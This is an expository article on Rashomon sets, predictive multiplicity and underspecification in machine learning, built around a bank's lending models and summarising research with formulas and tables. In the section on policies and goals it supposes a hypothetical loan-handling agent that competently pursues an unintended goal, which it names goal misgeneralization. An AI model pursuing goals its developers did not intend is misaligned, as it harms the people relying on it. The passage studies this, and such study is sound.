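# Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity as formal models of underspecification

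## Many models can fit the same data equally well

In statistics and machine learning, the Rashomon effect is the existence of many models that fit the same data about equally well but differ in some way that matters. Leo Breiman named the effect in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), and later researchers built several formal concepts on it. A Rashomon set is the set of near-best models for a given body of data. Predictive multiplicity occurs when those models make conflicting predictions, and underspecification occurs when models that score alike on the data at hand behave differently elsewhere. Researchers developed these ideas to study prediction. Whether the ideas also describe agents, which act on the world and may come to pursue a goal that nobody intended, is a newer and less settled question.

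### A lender and its models

A bank might have records of 10,000 past loans. Each record lists details about the applicant, such as income, debts and years in the current job, and whether the loan was repaid. The applicant's details are the *features* (statisticians say variables), and a *model* is any rule that uses them to predict whether the loan will be repaid. Training a model means searching a large collection of possible rules, called the *hypothesis class*, for one whose predictions match the records. The hypothesis class might contain every decision tree with at most five yes-or-no questions, or every setting of a neural network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers.

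To search, the program needs a score. A *loss* function L puts a number on how bad a single prediction is. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one; for a quantity it is the square of the gap between prediction and truth. The *empirical risk* of a model f is its average loss over the n training records,

R̂(f) = (1/n) · [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))],

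where xᵢ stands for the features of applicant i and yᵢ for what that applicant did. With the 1-or-0 loss, this is simply the share of past loans that the model gets wrong.

A model could reach a low empirical risk by memorising the records, so the bank holds some of them back as a *test set* and checks the error there too. This check assumes that future applicants resemble past ones. The *training distribution* describes how often each kind of applicant, with each outcome, appears in the source of the records. The *deployment distribution* describes the same thing for the applicants the bank uses the model to assess. A recession or a new branch in a farming district makes the two distributions differ, and a test set of old records can't reveal that difference.

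Changing the *random seed* also often produces a different model, even with the same data and code. The seed is the number that determines a neural network's random starting weights and, usually, the order of its training examples. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of research on the Rashomon effect, therefore classes the seed as an arbitrary choice rather than an intentional or conventional one.

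Suppose the bank trains ten networks from ten different random seeds, and each gets 9% of the test set wrong. The networks are equally good by the only score the bank has.

### How Breiman used the effect

In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), four people give contradictory accounts of a samurai's death and disagree even about who killed him. In Breiman's milder summary, the witnesses "all report the same facts" but tell different stories of what happened. His version suits statistics because the facts correspond to the data, which many models can fit about equally well while giving different accounts of what produced the data.

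Breiman's easiest example is a linear regression, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of variables. An analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses only five, which can be chosen in about 140,000 ways. Analysts usually pick the equation with the smallest total squared error, but Breiman says that there are generally many others within 1% of it. He gives three illustrative equations, which together use fourteen different variables. Only one variable appears twice, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. An analyst who used the weights to judge which variables matter would reach a different conclusion from each equation.

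More flexible models can also fit the same data about equally well in different ways. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, starting from new random weights each time. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

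Breiman quoted an earlier statement of this point by the statisticians Peter McCullagh and John Nelder, who wrote in 1989 that data "will often point with almost equal emphasis on several possible models" and that a statistician should accept this. He used their remark to criticize what he called the data modeling culture, to which most of his colleagues belonged. Statisticians in this culture assume that nature generates the data by a formula of some known form, estimate the weights in the formula, and interpret them as a description of nature's mechanism. One of his examples is a study of faculty salaries at a university, in which a regression gave gender a statistically significant weight. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Without settling whether the university discriminated, Breiman objected that the analysts had put their effort into the model when they should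 have asked whether the data could answer the question at all.

Breiman argued that a good fit is weak evidence that a model has captured how the data arose. Two statisticians can fit different kinds of model to the same data, and both models can pass the standard checks. If the models give different pictures of the mechanism, at least one picture is wrong. The checks cannot show which, because they only pass or reject a model, and they seldom reject one when there are more than a few variables. In a seven-dimensional regression that Breiman simulated, the standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relation was extremely curved. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, agrees that data modellers cannot verify their assumptions while many different models fit, but rejects Breiman's view that accurate models generally have to be complicated.

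Breiman recommended treating nature's mechanism as unknown and judging a model by its accuracy on data held out of training. His own trees and networks show that many models can still perform equally well by this standard. This matters less to someone who only wants forecasts, because if 32 networks forecast equally well, using any one of them loses little on average.

That defence holds only where new cases come from the same source as the old ones, as two commentators pointed out in replies published with the paper. David Cox noted that people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data, such as what would happen to cancer rates if medicine used 10% fewer X-rays. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the firm Fair, Isaac, observed that a test set is usually a random sample of the current population, and that populations change; his firm rebuilt some of its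 core products every 18 to 24 months. Breiman agreed with both, and for Hoadley's problem he recommended collecting data in the new context and using them. That is sensible advice for a credit score, but it helps only after conditions have changed, so it suits only people who can tolerate the errors made in the meantime.

### What equally good models can differ on

Models with the same score can differ in their predictions on familiar inputs, the features they rely on, their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and, if they are agents, the goals they pursue. People often mistake a result about one of these differences for a result about another.

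Predictions on familiar inputs can differ because models with equal error rates need not make the same errors. Suppose the bank's test set holds 1,000 applicants and each network misjudges 90 of them. Two networks that misjudge the same 90 people agree on everyone, but if their errors do not overlap, they disagree on 180 people, or 18% of the test set, despite identical scores. The predictions for those 180 people depend on the random seed. Researchers have studied this form, called predictive multiplicity, the most. It is covered in 35% of the 80 papers that Ganesh and colleagues reviewed.

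Two models can also agree on nearly every case while relying on different variables. Breiman reanalysed records of 155 hepatitis patients with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on each prediction. A forest using only variable 12 had an error of 14.3% in predicting which patients survived. A forest using only variable 17 had the same error, and a forest using both did no better. The two variables are highly correlated, so either can replace the other. Hoadley generalised this in a half-serious "Ping-Pong theorem", which says that for any accurate model in which some variable is important, there is an equally accurate one that does not need it. He based this on his experience as a practitioner and offered no proof. If it holds for the bank, a letter telling an applicant that income decided the matter describes only one network, and another that is just as accurate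 might have refused the same person because of debts.

Models that rely on different features make similar predictions as long as those features move together, which they may not do on unfamiliar inputs. Among the bank's old customers, for example, people with many years in one job may nearly always have had high incomes, so a model that relies on job tenure and one that relies on income would approve almost the same applicants. The two models diverge in the farming district, where people stay in badly paid jobs for decades. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes a large study of this problem by D'Amour and 39 colleagues, covering image classifiers, language systems, medical imaging and clinical risk prediction. They trained several versions of each system, which usually differed only in their random starting weights, and confirmed that the versions scored almost alike on the test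 set. On stress tests, such as pixelated images or scans from another type of camera, the versions varied far more, sometimes ten times as much. D'Amour regards this as the Rashomon effect at production scale, and he noticed only after the project that Breiman's 100 training runs had been a small version of the same experiment.

### Policies, rewards and goals

Everything so far concerns *supervised learning*, in which each training example comes with the right answer. An agent, by contrast, acts repeatedly, and its actions change the situation it faces next. Suppose the bank automates the handling of its existing loans. Each month a program receives the state of an account and does nothing, sends a reminder or offers a new payment plan. Its *policy* is the rule that determines its action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step,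 here the borrower's payment that month. The *return* is the total reward over a run, here the life of the loan, though many set-ups give later rewards less weight. *Reinforcement learning* searches for a policy with a high expected return, much as supervised learning searches for a model with a low empirical risk.

A bank could train two policies that earn the same return, a payment policy that gets borrowers to pay and an arrears policy that gets accounts out of arrears. As long as payment is the only way out of arrears, the two take the same action every month. Then the bank introduces an option to roll missed payments into a new loan. The payment policy uses the option only when it brings in money. The arrears policy competently applies it to every late account, and the bank's income falls. The bank's reward function was correct throughout, but no account in training got out of arrears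 without payment. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. Here *goal* can mean either the reward function that trained the policy or a reward function that describes what the policy's behaviour achieves, and for the arrears policy these are different functions.

The Rashomon effect can also occur in agents that make a sequence of decisions. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural-network policies from different seeds to imitate one optimal policy for a simulated taxi, which had to complete five passenger trips without running out of fuel. They used a model checker to compare the policies. This software computes the exact probability of every outcome, so the comparison didn't depend on the luck of individual runs. Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five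 trips, but many of these differed internally. Some gave more importance to the fuel level than to the taxi's position along one axis, while others did the reverse.

Gross and colleagues then gave five of these policies more trips to complete. With seven trips, two of the five never finished, one finished about 18% of the time, one 94% and one always. With nine trips, none of them finished, although an optimal policy still always did. So policies that nobody could tell apart in training can rely on different features and perform differently on a longer task. The experiment gives no evidence about goals, because the policies learned by imitation, without a reward function, and the researchers measured only whether the taxi completed its trips. The arrears policy's failure is of a different kind because it loses none of its capability, whereas a taxi that fails on the seventh trip has become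 less capable.

Ganesh and colleagues offer a definition that may be broad enough to cover all these cases. Two models exhibit multiplicity if they are close on every chosen measure of performance but far apart on some other measure, such as the share of conflicting predictions, the distance between two rankings of features, or the gap in accuracy on new data. Applying this definition to goals would require a measure of how far apart two policies' goals are. Behaviour in training cannot provide that measure, because the two policies may act alike there. In the bank's case, the difference appears only when the new loan option is introduced. Is a difference in goals just another difference in behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which the framework already covers, or does it need its own description?

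## The Rashomon set and the choices in its definition

The bank's ten networks are a small part of a Rashomon set, which contains every rule in the hypothesis class that scores about as well as they do. In symbols,

S(ε) = { f in F : R̂(f) ≤ R̂(f₀) + ε }.

F is the hypothesis class, R̂(f) is the empirical risk of model f, and f₀ is a benchmark model, often the best one in F. The tolerance ε is how far a model's empirical risk may exceed the benchmark's while the model still counts as equally good. If the benchmark has an error rate of 9% and ε is 1 percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in F with an error rate of at most 10%.

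An analyst who uses this definition has to choose the class, the loss, the records on which to compute it, the benchmark and ε. Each choice can add models to the set or remove them.

### How the class, the loss and the data change the set

Suppose the bank's hypothesis class contains only a neural network called A and four decision trees. The figures are invented. Log loss is a score that rises as a model gives less probability to what actually happened.

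| Model | Training error | Held-out error | Log loss in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (network) | 8.0% | 9.4% | 0.30 |
| B (tree) | 8.4% | 9.0% | 0.24 |
| C (tree) | 8.9% | 9.1% | 0.27 |
| D (tree) | 9.2% | 9.3% | 0.23 |
| E (tree) | 10.5% | 10.2% | 0.25 |

If the bank uses training error, takes the best model as its benchmark and sets ε at 1 percentage point, the limit is 9.0% and the Rashomon set is A, B and C.

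If a regulator forbids neural networks, A leaves the hypothesis class, B becomes the benchmark, the limit rises to 9.4%, and D enters the set. Enlarging the class can remove models from the set. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives an example with 100 data points and two yes-or-no features, where the label is positive if exactly one feature is present. No straight line separates the labels. Four linear classifiers tie for best with 25 errors each, and any two of them disagree on 50 data points. But if the class also includes decision trees that split on both features, one tree classifies all 100 data points correctly, and the four linear classifiers leave the set for any ε below 25 percentage points.

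The choice of loss matters because most training programs don't minimise the error rate directly. The error rate changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise, so they use a smoother *surrogate loss*, such as log loss. In the table, D has the lowest log loss, and a tolerance of 0.02 gives the set B, D and E. This set includes the model with the most training errors but excludes the one with the fewest, because that model was very confident when it was wrong. Marx and colleagues warn that a count of conflicting predictions over such a set can be too high or too low. They therefore searched for competing models by error rate, using integer programming, which is slower but can find exact optima.

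With held-out error, the limit is 10.0% and the set is A, B, C and D. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the set using training error. So do Marx and colleagues, who consider this reasonable because their simple linear classifiers make similar errors on new data. It is less reasonable for a network large enough to memorise its training records, because such a network has zero training error and a set built around it could exclude every model that predicts new cases well. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026), which studies neural networks, uses test-set error.

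Either kind of data is only a sample. The bank would really like to know which models have a low expected loss over the whole training distribution, but nobody can compute that set from finite records. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proved how much an analyst must widen ε to compensate. Suppose the bank wants the range of predictions that all truly good models would give one applicant. To cover that range with 95% probability, it must search the empirical set with ε increased by

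2B · √( ln(40) / 2n ),

where n is the number of records and B is the most by which a model's loss on one record can differ from the benchmark's. With the 1-or-0 loss and 10,000 records this comes to 2.7 percentage points, so a tolerance of 1 point becomes 3.7. That is a large margin when the best models have an error of 9%, and Fisher and colleagues use guarantees of this kind mainly to justify their estimates.

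All these definitions take one dataset as given. Ganesh and colleagues object that this leaves out the choices developers make when they collect and clean data, which also affect the model they end up with.

### The benchmark and the tolerance

The guarantee above assumes that the analyst fixed the benchmark without using the sample, so Fisher and colleagues prefer a prespecified reference model, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict injury severity. Semenova and colleagues instead use the model with the lowest empirical risk. Marx and colleagues define an ε-level set around a baseline classifier. In their experiments, the baseline is the classifier with the fewest errors, so that a poor baseline cannot cause conflicts.

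If the bank already uses D and takes it as the reference, the limit on training error becomes 10.2% and the set grows from three models to four. No model in the class has a lower risk than the best one, so for the same ε, a set built around any reference model in the class contains the set built around the best. The analyst can also set an absolute limit instead of using a reference model. Semenova and colleagues call the resulting set an anchored Rashomon set. A limit of 9% gives A, B and C, while a limit of 7% gives an empty set.

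| | Benchmark | Loss | Data | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Fixed reference model | Any; squared error in their main application | Whole distribution, estimated from a sample | 10% of the cross-validated loss in their application |
| Semenova and colleagues | Model with lowest empirical risk | Any | Training | Any value from zero up |
| Marx and colleagues | Baseline classifier, in practice the best | Error rate | Training | Large enough to include the likely best model in deployment |
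| Banerjee and colleagues | Reference model with satisfactory performance | Error rate | Test | Depends on the application |

Ganesh and colleagues use a pairwise definition, under which any two models in a set must be close on every chosen measure. The measures might include fairness as well as accuracy. This definition needs no benchmark, but the resulting sets can overlap. With training error as the measure and a threshold of 1 point, C can be in a set with A or with D, but A and D can't be in the same set.

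No single value of ε is correct for every problem. Even ε = 0 can leave several models, as in the 100-point example. Marx and colleagues usually want a positive value, because a model with slightly higher training error may perform best in use. They suggest making ε large enough that the set probably includes that model, and estimating the value needed from confidence intervals or theoretical bounds on the error on new data. For the bank, an error of 9% on 1,000 test applicants is uncertain by about 1.8 percentage points either way, so the bank has little reason to exclude a model that scores 1 point worse. Marx and colleagues also compute their measures for every value of ε and plot the results. This seems the safest approach, because readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the choice of ε.

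### Duplicates and neighbouring concepts

Two weight settings of a neural network can compute exactly the same function. For example, a layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and all of them give the same outputs if each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Counting these orderings as separate models would make the data seem to narrow the choice of model far less than they do, since every applicant would get the same answer from all of them. It would also distort any measurement of the set's size.

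The formal definition of Semenova and colleagues still counts two different models as two even if their predictions are identical, though they merge such models for a separate measure. Merging can also hide differences. The income and job-tenure models might agree on every old customer, but they disagree in the farming district. For questions about unfamiliar inputs, two models should count as one only if they give the same output for every possible input. By that standard, the taxi policies that matched in training but behaved differently on longer tasks were different models.

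Reordered hidden units are an example of what statisticians call non-identifiability, where different parameter values imply the same distribution of data, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Most members of a Rashomon set are not related in this way. If two networks misjudge different applicants, we might learn from more records that one is better. But more records need not reduce the set to one model, because models whose true error rates are within ε of the best still belong to it. The income and tenure models are an intermediate case. If the two features were perfectly correlated among old customers, no number of old records could distinguish the models, but records from the farming district could.

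A Rashomon set also differs from a *flat minimum*, a region around a network's trained weights in which the loss stays low. Some researchers think networks in such regions predict new data better. Semenova and colleagues point out that a flat minimum is one connected region of weight space, whereas a Rashomon set is a collection of functions that may be disconnected. The bank's ten networks could lie in ten separate low-loss regions and still belong to one Rashomon set. Decision trees could also belong to one, even though they have no continuous weights and therefore no flat minima.

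A *Bayesian posterior* is a probability distribution over models that combines prior beliefs with fit to the data. A Rashomon set assigns no probabilities to its models, and an unusual model that fits well belongs to it just as a conventional one does. An analyst could draw models from the posterior and count their conflicting predictions, but Marx and colleagues note that this may understate the disagreement, because the sample will miss some competing models.

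Classical statistics has a closer relative, the *profile likelihood interval*, which is the range a quantity takes over all models with near-maximum likelihood. Coker and colleagues (2018), cited by Fisher and colleagues, showed that this interval has the same form as a range over a Rashomon set. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and the benchmark is the best-fitting model, a 95% interval corresponds to ε of about 1.92/n, or 0.0002 for 10,000 records. This gives ε a statistical meaning, but only if the analyst knows the mathematical form of the likelihood, the kind of assumption Breiman criticised.

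A model can belong to the Rashomon set even if training would never produce it. Banerjee and colleagues treat each training run as a random draw from the set, after discarding runs that score too badly. Some members may come up often and others almost never, depending on the procedure's *inductive bias*, which is whatever in the architecture, initialisation and optimiser makes training favour some well-fitting models over others. Ten networks trained from ten seeds therefore show only part of what the procedure tends to produce. Any disagreement among them proves that good models can disagree, but other good models may still differ when all ten agree.

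### Variable importance as a range

Fisher and colleagues used the Rashomon set to revise a standard measure of how important a variable is. To measure how much a model relies on income, an analyst shuffles the income figures among the applicants, so that they no longer predict repayment, and computes the loss again. *Model reliance* is the loss with shuffled incomes divided by the ordinary loss. A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on income, and a value of 2 means that shuffling the incomes doubles the loss. Breiman's random forests use a similar measure based on one random shuffle, while Fisher and colleagues average over every pairing of one applicant with another's income.

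*Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set. If the highest value is close to 1, no good model relies much on the variable, and the analyst can drop it. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model relies on it. The range does not depend on which algorithm picks a model from the class.

For a linear model with squared error, the reliance on a variable X₁ follows from a formula:

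reliance = 1 + (2/e) · [ Cov(Y, X₁)·β₁ − β₂·Cov(X₂, X₁)·β₁ ].

Here e is the model's ordinary loss, β₁ and β₂ are the weights on the two variables, and Cov is the covariance. Suppose the bank predicts the amount repaid, Y, from income, X₁, and job tenure, X₂, and rescales all three to mean 0 and variance 1. Income and tenure each have a correlation of 0.8 with the amount repaid, and their correlation with each other is 0.95. A model with a weight of 0.4 on each variable has a loss of 0.344, very close to the minimum. Its reliance on income is 1 + (2/0.344) · (0.32 − 0.152), or about 2.0. A model with a weight of 0.8 on income alone has a loss of 0.36 and a reliance on income of 4.6. Putting that weight on tenure instead gives the same loss but a reliance on income of 1. With ε at 0.02, all three models belong to the Rashomon set, so the importance of income ranges from 1 to at least 4.6.

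Shuffling also pairs incomes with job tenures that rarely occur together. Fisher and colleagues therefore describe a conditional version, which swaps incomes only between people with the same tenure and so measures the information income adds beyond tenure. If the relations in the example are linear, the income-only model's value falls from 4.6 to about 1.2. The model relies heavily on income, but tenure provides most of the same information.

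In a real problem, the analyst cannot check every model and has to search for the lowest and highest reliance in the Rashomon set. Reliance is a ratio of two losses, which is awkward to minimise, so Fisher and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the losses instead. Let e be a model's ordinary loss, e′ its loss after shuffling, and t the highest loss the Rashomon set allows. For a given number γ, they find the smallest value m of γe + e′ over the whole model class. Every model then has e′/e ≥ m/e − γ. If m is not negative, every model in the Rashomon set has a reliance of at least m/t − γ, because its loss is at most t. A binary search finds the γ that gives the highest lower bound, and a similar search gives an upper bound. For linear models, each step is a quadratic problem that a computer can solve exactly. Fisher and colleagues left the computation for neural networks as an open problem.

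Using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Since they could not inspect COMPAS, they studied models that predict its scores for violent reoffending. They used 500 records to fix the class, the reference model and ε, and the other 2,873 to compute the ranges. Reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. The ranges do not overlap, so every good model in the class relied more on the second group of variables than any good model relied on race and sex.

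Applying this result to COMPAS itself requires assuming that the class contains a good model that relies on each group of variables as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check. The class also limited the range directly, since 3.61 was the highest value for any model in it, good or bad. COMPAS could therefore rely on the second group more heavily than the range suggests. Low reliance on race also does not show that race has little influence on the score, because arrest rates differ by race and a record of prior offences can partly stand in for race, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge.

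Their simulations show how much the results depend on the model class. They fitted linear models to data with an increasingly curved true relation and checked whether the resulting intervals contained the true reliance. Under moderate curvature, intervals from the Rashomon set still worked, while ordinary intervals based on one fitted model per resample had begun to fail. The Rashomon intervals were two to four times as wide. Under strong curvature both methods failed, and larger samples generally made the errors worse because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

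Explanations of single decisions vary across the Rashomon set too. Ganesh and colleagues cite many studies in which equally good models gave conflicting scores for how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They also cite work on counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what change would have reversed the decision. A change that reverses one model's decision often doesn't reverse another's. An applicant who raises her income on the bank's advice may be refused again if the bank has meanwhile switched to an equally accurate model that relies on job tenure.

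## How the size of a Rashomon set is measured

Three of the five models in the bank's table belonged to the Rashomon set, so the size of that set is simply 3. Counting works for any finite hypothesis class, but a model with adjustable weights has infinitely many settings. Semenova and colleagues therefore define the *Rashomon volume* as

V(ε) = ∫ ρ(f) df, with the integral over all f in S(ε).

Here ρ is a *prior*, a weighting of the models, which the analyst chooses before looking at the data. If ρ is the same for every setting of the models' weights, V is an ordinary length, area or volume. If the class is finite and every model counts equally, V is the number of good models.

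The *Rashomon ratio* is this volume divided by the volume of the whole hypothesis class. It equals the probability that a model drawn at random from the prior is good. For the bank's five models, the ratio is 60% if all five have the same prior probability, but 75% if network A has half the probability and the four trees share the rest equally. The ratio also depends on the bounds of the class. If a model has two weights and the analyst lets them range from −100 to 100 instead of −10 to 10, the denominator grows a hundredfold, while the set of good models may not change.

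### The least-squares case

For linear regression, a formula gives the volume. Let X be the table of features, with n rows and p columns, y the list of outcomes and w the p weights. The empirical risk is the average squared error, (1/n)·‖Xw − y‖². Write ŵ for the best weights, δ for the difference w − ŵ, and G for the matrix XᵀX/n. Expanding the square gives

R̂(w) = R̂(ŵ) + (2/n)·δᵀXᵀ(Xŵ − y) + δᵀGδ.

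The middle term is zero, because the slope of the risk is zero at its minimum. A model therefore belongs to the Rashomon set exactly when δᵀGδ ≤ ε. This inequality describes an ellipsoid centred on ŵ. Its half-length along each axis is √(ε/g), where g is the eigenvalue of G for that axis. Multiplying the half-lengths together, and then by the volume of a ball of radius 1, gives

V(ε) = [π^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1)] · ε^(p/2) / √(det G).

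The bracket is the volume of the ball, which is π when p = 2. (Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial.)

Suppose the bank again rescales income and job tenure to mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be their correlation. The determinant det G is 1 − r², and the area of the Rashomon set is πε/√(1 − r²). Raising r from 0 to 0.99 multiplies the area by 7.1, but the set grows in only one direction. With ε at 0.02, the set changes from a circle of radius 0.14 to a thin ellipse with half-lengths of 0.10 and 1.41. Along the long axis, one weight rises as the other falls. The bank can therefore shift a full unit of weight from income to tenure, starting from the best model, and still have a good model. Such models would disagree mainly in places like the farming district.

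Semenova and colleagues point out that the outcomes y do not appear in the formula. The outcomes determine where the ellipsoid lies but not how large it is. As long as ε is a fixed amount, the same features give the same volume whether they predict repayment almost perfectly or not at all. If the analyst sets ε as a percentage of the best model's loss, the outcomes do affect the volume, because a higher loss makes ε larger.

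Semenova and colleagues state the result for ridge regression, which adds a penalty of C times the sum of the squared weights. They also use total rather than average squared error, so ε is in those units:

V(ε) = [π^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1)] · ε^(p/2) / √(det(XᵀX + C·I)),

where I is the identity matrix. The same expansion confirms this formula, and setting C to 0 and replacing ε with nε gives the earlier one. Two of their remarks about it are wrong, however. They give the rise in risk as δᵀXᵀXδ, which leaves out the penalty's share, C·δᵀδ. They also claim that when C = 1, adding a feature that is a combination of existing ones leaves the volume unchanged. The new feature adds a dimension, so a length becomes an area, and it changes the other eigenvalues too.

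### How fast the volume shrinks

In least squares, halving ε divides the volume by 2^(p/2). *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, has a more general law. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number of at least 1, and λ is the *learning coefficient*. Apart from the logarithmic factor, λ is the slope of a plot of log V against log ε. For least squares, log V is a constant plus (p/2)·log ε, so λ = p/2 and m = 1.

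This holds only if det G is not zero. If income and tenure were perfectly correlated, the ellipse would become an endless strip. Within any bounded range of weights, the strip's area is proportional to its width, which is proportional to √ε. The learning coefficient, which is the exponent of ε, therefore falls to 1/2, although the model still has two weights. A correlation of 0.99 would change only the constant c.

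Neural networks have less obvious kinds of redundant weights. A minimal example is a network that multiplies income by w₁ and then by w₂, where income is unrelated to the outcome. The excess risk is (w₁w₂)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region where the excess risk is at most ε has area 4√ε·(1 + ½·ln(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, this area is 0.22. If the excess risk were w₁² + w₂², as for two uncorrelated features in least squares, the area would be 0.0003, about 700 times smaller. The number of weights therefore doesn't reliably indicate how tightly data constrain a network.

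The law holds as ε approaches zero, and it applies to the expected loss over the training distribution, not the average loss over a finite set of records. It does not give the volume at a tolerance as large as one percentage point, which is the kind the bank would use.

### Counting every good model

Decision trees have no weights to integrate over, and there are too many to check one by one. With ten yes-or-no features and a depth of at most four, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) still list every good one, using an algorithm called TreeFARMS. They score a tree by its training error plus a fixed penalty for each leaf, an end point where the tree makes a prediction. They count a tree as good if its score is within a chosen percentage of the lowest score, so their tolerance is relative.

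TreeFARMS starts by finding the best score with an existing optimiser. If that score is 0.140, a tolerance of 10% sets the limit at 0.154. The algorithm then builds trees piece by piece and drops a partial tree as soon as it can show that no completion will score within the limit. For example, if a partial tree has four leaves, with a penalty of 0.01 each, and its finished leaves already misclassify 12% of all applicants, its minimum score is 0.16 even if the rest of the tree makes no errors. The algorithm can therefore discard it and all its extensions. It raises the minimum score further by counting unavoidable errors on applicants with identical features but different outcomes, since any tree gives them the same prediction.

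The good trees also have to fit in memory. With 10,000 records, a tree's error rate can take only 10,001 values, so huge numbers of trees have the same error rate. TreeFARMS groups subtrees with equal scores and stores which groups can be combined. If any of 1,000 left subtrees can be combined with any of 1,000 right subtrees, it can represent all million trees by storing two lists of 1,000 subtrees.

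The table uses the run times and rates that Xin and colleagues report for a leaf penalty of 0.01. The tolerance was 10%, except for the voting records, where it was 15%.

| Data | Records | Run time | Good trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk2 (an artificial benchmark) | 169 | 46 seconds | about 106 million |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,907 | 3 seconds | about 265,000 |
| FICO (credit risk) | 10,459 | 64 minutes | about 81,000 |
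| Votes in the US Congress | 435 | 17 seconds | 1 |

A count of good models means little without the settings used to produce it. When Xin and colleagues halved the leaf penalty on COMPAS and raised the tolerance to 15%, the number of good trees rose to about 10¹².

Several ordinary methods of producing varied trees were also run for the same amount of time. On COMPAS, random forests found about 200 of the 265,000 good trees. On Monk2, a Bayesian sampler produced only 488 distinct trees, and almost none were good. Measuring how much these methods missed requires a complete list of the good trees.

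Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, did the same for rule lists. A rule list is a chain of if-then rules that ends in a default, such as "if there are more than three prior offences, predict reoffending; otherwise predict no reoffending". Their algorithm extends each list one rule at a time and follows one branch to its end before starting the next. It needs little memory because it does not have to store the lists it has already found. On COMPAS, with ε at 15 percentage points, it found all 23,354 good lists of at most three rules in about 1,000 seconds. An earlier method that calls an optimiser repeatedly found 40 in 6,000 seconds.

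Sparse additive models add up separate contributions from a few features. Measuring their Rashomon set takes both counting and integration, because the choice of features is discrete but the weights are continuous. Under squared error, each choice of features has its own ellipsoid. If a is the gap in risk between the best model with those features and the best model overall, the ellipsoid's tolerance is ε − a, and choices with a > ε contribute nothing. In Breiman's example of five variables out of 30, there are about 140,000 choices to check. With log loss, the regions are only approximately ellipsoids.

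### Sampling when enumeration fails

Because the ratio is a probability, an analyst can estimate it for larger classes by drawing models at random from the prior and recording what share are good. Coming within t of the true ratio with probability 1 − α takes at most ln(2/α)/(2t²) draws, or about 18,400 for an error of 1 percentage point and 95% confidence.

That guarantee is of little use when the ratio is tiny. Semenova and colleagues estimated the ratio for trees of depth seven on 38 classification data sets, with ε at 5 percentage points. They describe ratios of 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸% as large and ratios of 10⁻⁴⁰% or less as small. Random draws would almost never hit such a set, so they used *importance sampling*, which draws models from a different distribution q that favours good ones and weights each good model by ρ/q instead of 1. To sample from q, they labelled each tree's leaves according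 to the training data. They drew 250,000 trees for each training subset, with five or ten subsets per data set.

These figures are hard to interpret. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, which can be labelled in 2¹²⁸ ways if there are two possible labels. If only one labelling of each tree were good, the ratio could not exceed 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁷%. The ratios that Semenova and colleagues call large are close to this limit, which suggests that the number of leaves largely determines their order of magnitude. But some trees stay good when one leaf has the wrong label, and a sampler that always gives every leaf its best label would miss these mislabelled versions, so the measured ratio would be too low.

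Sampling is easier once TreeFARMS has stored a set in compact form, because a program can then draw good trees directly, each with equal probability. Xin and colleagues suggest this for sets that are too large to list, such as the set of 10¹² trees on COMPAS. In tests on smaller sets, sampling 25% of the good trees was usually enough to recover each variable's range of importance.

Semenova and colleagues also propose an indirect test that needs little computation. They ran five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on the same 38 data sets. The algorithms' accuracies were within about 5 percentage points of each other wherever the ratio was large, but they were also similar on some data sets with small ratios. If the bank's algorithms perform very differently, it therefore has some evidence that the ratio is small, but similar performance is much weaker evidence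 about the ratio.

### The Rashomon curve

Semenova and colleagues then compared the ratio across classes of increasing complexity. For each of the 38 data sets, they used trees of depth one to seven and plotted the logarithm of the ratio against the lowest training error in each class. As the trees get deeper, the error at first falls while the ratio stays about the same or rises. Then the error barely changes while the ratio drops sharply, so the plot looks like the Greek letter Γ. They found the same shape on 14 regression data sets, where they used polynomials of degree one to eight and measured volume instead of the ratio. All 52 data sets followed the pattern, though some showed only one arm of the Γ.

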